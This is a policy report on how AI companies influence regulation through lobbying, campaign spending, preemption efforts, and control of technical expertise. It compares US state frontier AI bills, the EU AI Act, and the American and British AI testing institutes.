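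The free-speech objection to spending limits is that people need money to reach a large audience, so a limit on spending is a limit on political speech. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument for independent spending, on the ground that money not coordinated with a candidate doesn't corrupt the candidate. The way super PACs operate somewhat weakens that reasoning, because a legislator can be grateful for $1 million of advertising, or afraid of it, without having discussed it with anyone.

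Disclosure is easier to defend in court, and *Citizens United* itself upheld disclosure rules. Opponents of disclosure rely on a 1958 Supreme Court decision that stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list. *Complaint against Anthony Albence and Kathy Jennings* (2026), a lawsuit against Delaware officials, cites that decision to argue that compelled disclosure violates freedom of association.

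The objection that disclosure deters donors has some force in AI politics. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists a $5,000 donor who works at OpenAI, whose president is one of the main funders of the opposing network. Other employees might not donate if their managers could see their names. The objection is much weaker for a company or billionaire giving millions, who has little to fear from an employer and considerable power over others. A high reporting threshold would keep most employees' donations private while revealing these large ones. It would also expose many of the donors behind Public First Action, so safety advocates would have to accept more scrutiny of their own donors.

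More disclosure would not help the 50 legislators in the earlier example, because the fund wants them to know about its $10 million. A reform would help only if it shrank the fund or guaranteed the targeted legislator enough money to reply. The Supreme Court forbids limits on independent spending, and in 2011 it also struck down an Arizona system that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them. Flat public grants and public matching of small donations are still legal, but they would go to every eligible candidate, including those nobody had threatened.

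## Lobbying to block or weaken safety laws

An industry that opposes an AI safety bill can lobby to block it, by persuading a committee to ignore it or a governor to veto it. It can also lobby to weaken the bill, by persuading legislators to cover fewer companies, cut the fines, or replace a duty to be careful with a duty to publish a plan. A weak law may suit the industry better than no law, because legislators can say they have dealt with the problem and may not return to it for years. AI companies have tried both tactics in the states since 2024. At the federal level, some have also sought preemption, which would override many state laws at once.

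### What the companies report spending

The companies reported the figures below in their quarterly federal filings. The figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group opposed to corporate influence.

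| Company | April–June 2026 | Other recent figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million in July–September 2026 |
| Google | $3.57 million (Axios) or $5.3 million (Issue One, for its parent Alphabet) | |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.1 million in all of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.9 million in all of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Nearly $3 million in all of 2025 |
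| Andreessen Horowitz | | $660,000 in January–March 2026 |

Spending rose again in the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. POGO evidently counts more spending than Issue One does, since its figures work out to about $6.1 million for the spring, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

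According to Issue One, the five technology companies in the table and Microsoft paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Sludge (2026) reports that Public Citizen counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI for all clients in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, though this includes anyone whose filings mentioned AI, autonomous systems or data centres.

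These totals don't measure how hard each company fought AI safety rules. Meta also lobbied on child safety, privacy and energy. Nvidia's lobbying budget was only $640,000 in 2024 and grew while the company was trying to regain the right to sell its best chips to China. Anthropic lobbied on safety standards, which it broadly supports. It outspent OpenAI in the spring, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

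Federal lobbying forms omit most of what one would want to know. In July 2026 a small firm registered to lobby for Andreessen Horowitz on a cryptocurrency bill. Raab Government Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) names the bill and the lobbyist, a former policy aide to Senator Mitch McConnell. The form has no space for saying whether the client wants the bill passed, changed or stopped, or for listing the officials the lobbyist will meet. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals, most public relations, and a founder's own calls. They show that a company took an interest in a subject, but finding out what it asked for requires looking at letters, testimony and successive drafts of a bill.

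### Three attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Senate rules confine such bills to taxing and spending, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

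The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it because the deal had collapsed. Still, the largest technology companies had wanted the moratorium, and they could not keep a Senate majority for it when governors and attorneys general of both parties opposed it.

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December after more objections from both parties. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

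Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, Trump's order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money, and White House aides to draft a federal law. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg reports that Andreessen Horowitz helped shape the order and that, according to a former White House official, the firm's chief lobbyist can veto any AI proposal. Both claims rest on press reports, not documents, and one former official's account is thin evidence of a veto. Marc Andreessen had stated the firm's general position publicly the month before the order, writing that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer".

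In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and in May the legislature replaced that law with a narrower one. The governor had disliked the law since signing it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it, so the suit may only have sped up the change. The order has deterred other states less than its supporters hoped. New York finished its frontier AI law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted another in July.

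In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that the bill would write existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

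Senate negotiators went further in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In 2025, the industry's allies had offered nothing in exchange for preemption, and safety advocates had hardly dared to ask for the power to block models. More capable models and worse poll numbers for the industry probably did more to bring about these concessions than any advocate did.

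No such bill has become law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but sees some chance of a federal standard.

### One standard or none

The case for a single national standard is strong. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily make separate versions for California and Texas. In practice the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, and people in the other 49 states have no vote there. If states define a serious incident differently or set different deadlines, companies spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on testing. A start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford the lawyers.

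The federal government also knows more than the states. It holds classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, runs the centre that tests AI models, and handles relations with China. Washington regulates aircraft safety for similar reasons, and few people would want each state to set its own rules. A good federal law would also protect people in the many states that have no AI safety law. Someone very worried about AI catastrophe could accept all of these points.

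The point about start-ups is the weakest when applied to frontier safety laws, because the main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The three laws also share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the others. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger against the hundreds of state bills on hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and pricing.

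None of these arguments supports overriding state laws before a federal standard exists. If California requires a company to report a dangerous incident and Congress cancels that duty without replacing it, the company no longer has to report it. General laws on fraud or negligence might survive, but they mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard also weakens companies' incentive to accept one. While state laws are in force, a company that dislikes them has a reason to accept a federal standard that would replace them. Once Congress has cancelled the state laws, the company gets what it wants as long as Congress doesn't act, and in most years Congress doesn't act on most subjects. This is why advocates who favour a national standard can still oppose a moratorium. They would rather have a federal floor, which lets states add stricter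 rules, than a ceiling. A three-year suspension is less dangerous than a ten-year one because companies would have to bargain again sooner.

### Three state bills, clause by clause

California's SB 1047, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all concern models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but their other clauses differ a great deal.

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
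| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
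| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | Forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Accounts conflict | No annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

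The most important change was dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let a court consider whether a developer had acted reasonably. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents, so a company with a poor plan can comply.

The penalties shrank too. For a model that took $200 million of computation to train, a first violation could have cost up to $20 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under the original RAISE Act. It now costs at most $1 million in either state, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. These companies probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

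#### SB 1047

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Andreessen Horowitz paid a Sacramento lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against the bill, according to the Revolving Door Project. In July 2024 Anthropic, the AI company best known for caring about safety, asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators did much of what it asked, and the resulting changes are some of the best-documented cuts to the bill. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

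Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in dangerous settings. Some computer scientists had made the same objection, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. These were reasonable grounds for a veto, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and puts its main duties on the largest companies. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mostly in requiring less, which suggests that the stricter requirements mattered more to Newsom's decision than he acknowledged in his veto message.

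#### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of academics for advice, and in June 2025 the panel recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 follows those recommendations closely, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. Andreessen Horowitz has paid the same Sacramento firm $360,000 since 2025 to oppose SB 53 and lobby on several other AI bills.

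OpenAI subpoenaed some of the bill's supporters during the debate. It also asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements. The law has a similar provision only for incident reports, where state officials may accept an equivalent federal rule. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. They may have done so to persuade Newsom to sign, since he had already vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, whether or not a company asked them to.

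#### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the industry then had six months to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislative leaders promise to pass later in return for a signature. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, these range from technical corrections to significant dilution. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 in return for promised amendments.

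Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the lower penalties and the new revenue threshold, which replaced a threshold based on spending on computation (DLA Piper, 2025). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), California's text replaced much of the bill, but some of the bill's original provisions survived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's, and that the act gained a new office in the state's financial regulator.

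Sources disagree about what happened to New York's audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says New York passed the requirement and then "quietly stripped" it amid heavy industry influence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) says New York's law required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply.

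Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to opposing pressure from the technology industry and from sponsors who wanted stronger rules. The Revolving Door Project names Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI among the companies that lobbied, and reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid one firm $50,000 to work on the act. By then, Leading the Future was also attacking Alex Bores, the act's co-author.

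Of these bills, this one comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Its text changed in the industry's favour after the legislature had voted, and the companies had pushed for that. But Hochul had a good reason of her own to copy California. Matching laws are cheaper to comply with, and a law like California's would make New York a less obvious target for the order Trump had signed eight days earlier. A governor who wanted only consistency would have asked for most of the same amendments. It is also arguable whether the changes harmed the public, since there was no agreed way to measure an "unreasonable risk".

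### Illinois and liability for catastrophes

In Illinois, the two leading AI companies backed opposing bills. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have had to publish a safety plan, and would have lost the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

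OpenAI backed SB 3444 that spring. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would have required safety plans, child protection plans and incident reports, and would have made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar very low, because liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. For example, a company that stores explosives pays for an explosion even if it was careful. Under SB 3444, victims would have had to prove that a developer was reckless with a system that its own developers do not fully understand. Some limit on liability is defensible, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any developer and US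 nuclear power plants have had a cap for decades. But nuclear operators must carry insurance and pay into a common fund for victims, and SB 3444 offered victims nothing comparable.

In May OpenAI retreated, stating in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). A month earlier, an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach as a way of reducing serious harm. The company may have cared mostly about the transparency clauses all along, but the outrage between the two statements more likely explains the change.

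Both companies then supported another bill, SB 315, which follows the California and New York template and adds a yearly outside audit. Trade associations including TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed or criticised the audits, arguing that no standards or certified auditors existed. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The delay leaves some time to train auditors.

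The audit is modest because it checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, made this criticism at the signing. The law also preempts local rules by barring Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI.

Groups linked to Andreessen Horowitz publicly disagreed about SB 315. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes the firm, criticised it. The Revolving Door Project cites a journalist's suggestion that Andreessen Horowitz was hedging its bets. It is at least as likely that Leading the Future has to please more than one donor, since its other main donor is OpenAI's president and OpenAI supported the bill.

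### Europe as a comparison

The European Union's AI law is stricter than any American state's, and companies lobbied hard against parts of it. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, OpenAI urged officials not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the most capable general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had pressed for this, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the company and held shares in it. Mistral argued that heavy rules would leave Europe dependent on American models.

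Mistral and the three governments lost on the main point. The final act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. By default, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The lobbying did win lighter duties for some open models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

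Since then, the industry has had more success seeking delays. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in a package called the digital omnibus. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the deadline for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to set an August 2028 deadline for AI built into regulated products. The Commission could cite a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were late.

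The duties that matter most for AI safety, those on general-purpose models, were not part of that delay. They have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them. Companies won a postponement of the rules that burdened thousands of ordinary European businesses, but frontier developers, who had fewer allies, did not get the same relief.

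### Where the companies won and lost

AI companies did best when one official made the decision and worst in open votes. They got a veto from Governor Newsom, a rewritten law from Governor Hochul and an executive order from President Trump, but they lost when the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws and when the Illinois House unanimously approved audits. Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict some of this, since a governor's private negotiation over penalties attracts far less attention than a moratorium on every state's laws. But SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was one of the most publicized technology bills in years. Legislators may also vote more boldly when they expect a governor to soften the result, in which case a lopsided vote is poor evidence of how much they wanted the bill.

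The companies also disagreed about legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed a liability shield that OpenAI had endorsed. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were prepared to accept a law requiring safety plans, incident reports and even audits, much of which they already did voluntarily. Their support made such laws easier to pass but may have hindered stronger ones, because a governor could satisfy both the safety groups and the largest developers without going further.

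SB 53 had a similar double effect. Hochul used its text to cut back the bill New York's legislature had passed, while Illinois used it as a base and added audits. Legislators elsewhere can now copy a law that large developers already obey, which removes much of opponents' argument that state laws create a patchwork. Restoring the ban on releasing dangerous models would be far harder, because the first state to do it would again be the only one with such a rule.

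## Control over the expertise governments rely on

Legislators who copy SB 53 still have to decide which models are dangerous and what counts as a serious incident, and most of the people who could advise them work for AI companies. Whoever supplies the facts can shape a policy without giving politicians money. Even honest, independent officials may reach the industry's conclusions because they rely on information it provides.

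### How firms come to define the problem

Information capture occurs when officials depend on an industry for the facts they need to regulate it. A frontier AI firm has the model, the training data, the records of how customers use the model, and the specialists who understand all of these. An official writing a rule about models that could help someone make a biological weapon has none of them and has to ask the firm. Dickinson points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

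The company then decides what to disclose. Without lying, it might share a test in which its model refused dangerous requests and leave out a less flattering one. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers said little about what was in their training data. Companies have decent reasons for some secrecy, since rivals could copy their methods and criminals could exploit a detailed account of a model's weaknesses. But an official without independent access can't tell whether a company that cites these risks is withholding information because of them.

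Officials may eventually describe the problem in the firms' terms. If a company's test scores are the only evidence about a model, a dispute about whether anyone should release that kind of model becomes a dispute about the scores. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Groups with views on jobs or civil liberties but no engineers find it hard to take part.

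SB 53 may be an example. In 2023 Anthropic published a plan for what it would do as its models became more dangerous, and other developers followed. Two years later the law made such plans compulsory. One of the experts had worried in early 2024 that voluntary promises would set the agenda for regulation. The companies' plans may also have been the best starting point available, because hardly anyone else had tried to manage these risks in practice.

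Regulators can also have too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture", but this report uses "information overload" to keep it distinct. Agencies must consider the significant comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if they don't. Companies therefore have a reason to submit anything they might later want to use in court, and the law does little to make them selective. A charity with two analysts cannot follow a 10,000-page record the way a firm with fifty can. Wagner (2011) adds that legal doctrines meant to open up decisions have left many of them obscure to everyone except well-informed insiders.

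Cultural capture can happen even when officials are well informed. The law professor James Kwak described it in 2013 to help explain weak financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people in their social networks, and people they regard as having higher status. Engstrom (2013) calls it "the creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasts it with the older theory, in which some interests win because they are better organised. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who admires a founder and agrees with them may simply have heard a convincing argument.

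### What experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. The answers put information well ahead of money.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
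| Academic capture | Influence researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Choose which facts to release | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

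The experts mostly described academic capture as dependence rather than corruption. Research on large models needs computing power that universities lack and companies can lend, so academics tend to study what is useful to the lender. A company can also find a professor who already agrees with it and offer an advisory post or pay for time off teaching, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

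The comments on status come closest to Kwak's theory. One expert thought some elected officials echoed executives because they wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives dismissing outside critics as out of date, saying that only people who build AI understand it. But nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak found financial regulators had with finance.

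These interviews are good evidence of what well-placed observers believed, but not of how much each channel achieved. Wei and colleagues recruited people partly through their own contacts and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms before asking which were relevant, and this probably prompted some answers. Each channel's count is the number of interviews in which it came up as important, so a channel everybody mentioned could still have changed very little.

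The interviewees' jobs matter too. Only two of the 17 interviews were classed as government, one with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. Most of the others worked in universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, where people see industry funding of research directly but usually hear about private meetings second-hand. The interviews also predate Leading the Future, and donations would surely come up more than four times today.

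### Evidence in public comments

Written comments to federal agencies show more directly what companies tell officials. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, and most comments are public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) gives the first large count of the evidence in comments on AI.

Tran and colleagues found 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with mass-produced duplicates, and kept 2,664. They used a language model to extract every citation, checked the model's accuracy against comments they had marked by hand, and sorted the sources into research, legal texts, government documents and websites. They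 then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses supplied less evidence than any other type of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of that length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did. The comments therefore showed no sign of companies overwhelming agencies with technical literature, as Wagner's theory might predict they would.

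Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. About 16 per cent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities, so the figures don't support the suggestion in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the works were preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed.

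The study doesn't show whether regulators used any of this evidence. Many of the proposals never became rules, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the comments. Research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

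A count of citations is also an imperfect measure of information capture. A frontier AI firm's most valuable knowledge is usually unpublished, so the firm cannot cite it. A company might also write a short, thinly sourced comment because it has already made its case in a meeting. The study's "business" category includes every kind of company that commented, and frontier developers are a tiny part of it. The study is good evidence that industry does not dominate the public record on AI, but it offers little evidence about private conversations.

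### How witnesses framed AI for the Senate

Companies also testify publicly before Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it because they carry American values.

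The best example concerns AI's benefits. Sam Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not yet do this. At the next hearing the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without repeating Altman's qualification.

Other examples are weaker. Leach pairs a statement by Nvidia's chief scientist that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor, as if the senator had got the idea from the company. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Nvidia's witness appeared at the third. The most extravagant claim about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety. Politicians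 and academics evidently already held some of these ideas.

Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but 21 people testified, so industry's exact share is unclear. Leach also classes Yoshua Bengio, another prominent safety advocate, as partly from industry. After hearing from executives, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley still proposed in September 2023 that developers of advanced AI should need a licence from an independent body. Altman had himself suggested licensing that May. Congress never passed the proposal, but the hearings don't show whether the witnesses' framing contributed to that.

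### The American testing centre

A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies choose to say. In November 2023, President Biden's Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute to do this within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute could develop tests and publish guidance, but it had no power to make companies share models or to block releases. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and late that year it published joint test results with its British counterpart.

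In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also became the industry's main point of contact in government and had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency that must both serve and check an industry may neglect one of those jobs. Wei and colleagues had listed such double mandates among the possible outcomes of capture, though in early 2024 none of their experts thought companies were trying to achieve capture by changing the structure of government bodies. The new mandate suited the industry, but it is weak evidence of the industry's influence because Trump had promised a break with Biden's AI policy before taking office.

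The centre has a budget of $10 million a year. In 2025 Altman said Meta was offering some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. A bonus a tenth that size would use up the centre's entire annual budget.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and Burns was out within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because of the Anthropic job, while the administration was fighting the company. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and then resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).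 *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Meanwhile the White House was taking more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that around the time Burns left, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under them. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards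 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer released its findings on the safety of particular AI systems. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked a council of science advisers for a report on risks, and that the United States would keep its lead.

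Critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre may be more useful in an emergency if its results reach the president quickly, but the same arrangement makes it easier to suppress a result that embarrasses a favoured company.

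No public evidence, including in these reports, connects a founder or investor to the new reporting line, the end of publication or the departure of either director. David Sacks was close to the White House's AI policy throughout, which gave him an opportunity to influence these decisions but doesn't show that he did. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which counts against the idea that the largest developers wanted to weaken it. This doesn't fully clear the industry, because a company can want a well-funded tester and still prefer that it keep its results private.

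Presidential control is enough to explain the facts, without any influence from founders. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reports that the federal government has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump took office, including in health research, where AI companies have little at stake. Agencies had also been competing for the testing role since at least the talks on the May order. If anything, the Burns affair shows the government punishing a connection with one AI company. A rival of Anthropic might have encouraged this, but this is only a possibility. The claim would be much stronger if investigators found a completed report that was bad for a company, a request from that company to withhold it, and an order that followed.

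### Moving between companies and government

People who move between government and the AI industry usually hold less senior posts than czar or director. Wei and colleagues describe AI companies hiring lobbying firms staffed by former congressional aides. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed forums on AI, though it is large enough that it might have had two seats anyway. One expert predicted that companies would compete hardest for the staff who wrote the first AI rules, because they would know both the text and everyone involved in it.

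The experts disagreed in early 2024 about how much this mattered, and some thought it wasn't yet a serious problem. Better evidence comes from the American patent office, where the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Favouritism can be measured there because examiners make thousands of similar decisions. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI officials, who make few such decisions.

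Companies can also help pay for technical staff inside government, as some donors concerned about AI safety have done. Such staff reduce officials' ignorance, which is the root cause of information capture. They may also change what policies officials propose. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could reflect capture or a better understanding of the subject.

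### Britain's better-funded institute

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press, though the two were founded at about the same time. It can therefore employ far more specialists and build its own tests, and its officials are better able to notice when a company's account leaves something out.

The institute still has no legal right to test companies' models, so it needs their consent. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers promised early access to their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not provided it. Access later improved, and the institute has tested many important models before release. But a company that disliked a report could refuse access next time. Staff might soften a finding to avoid this, although there is no direct evidence that they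 have.

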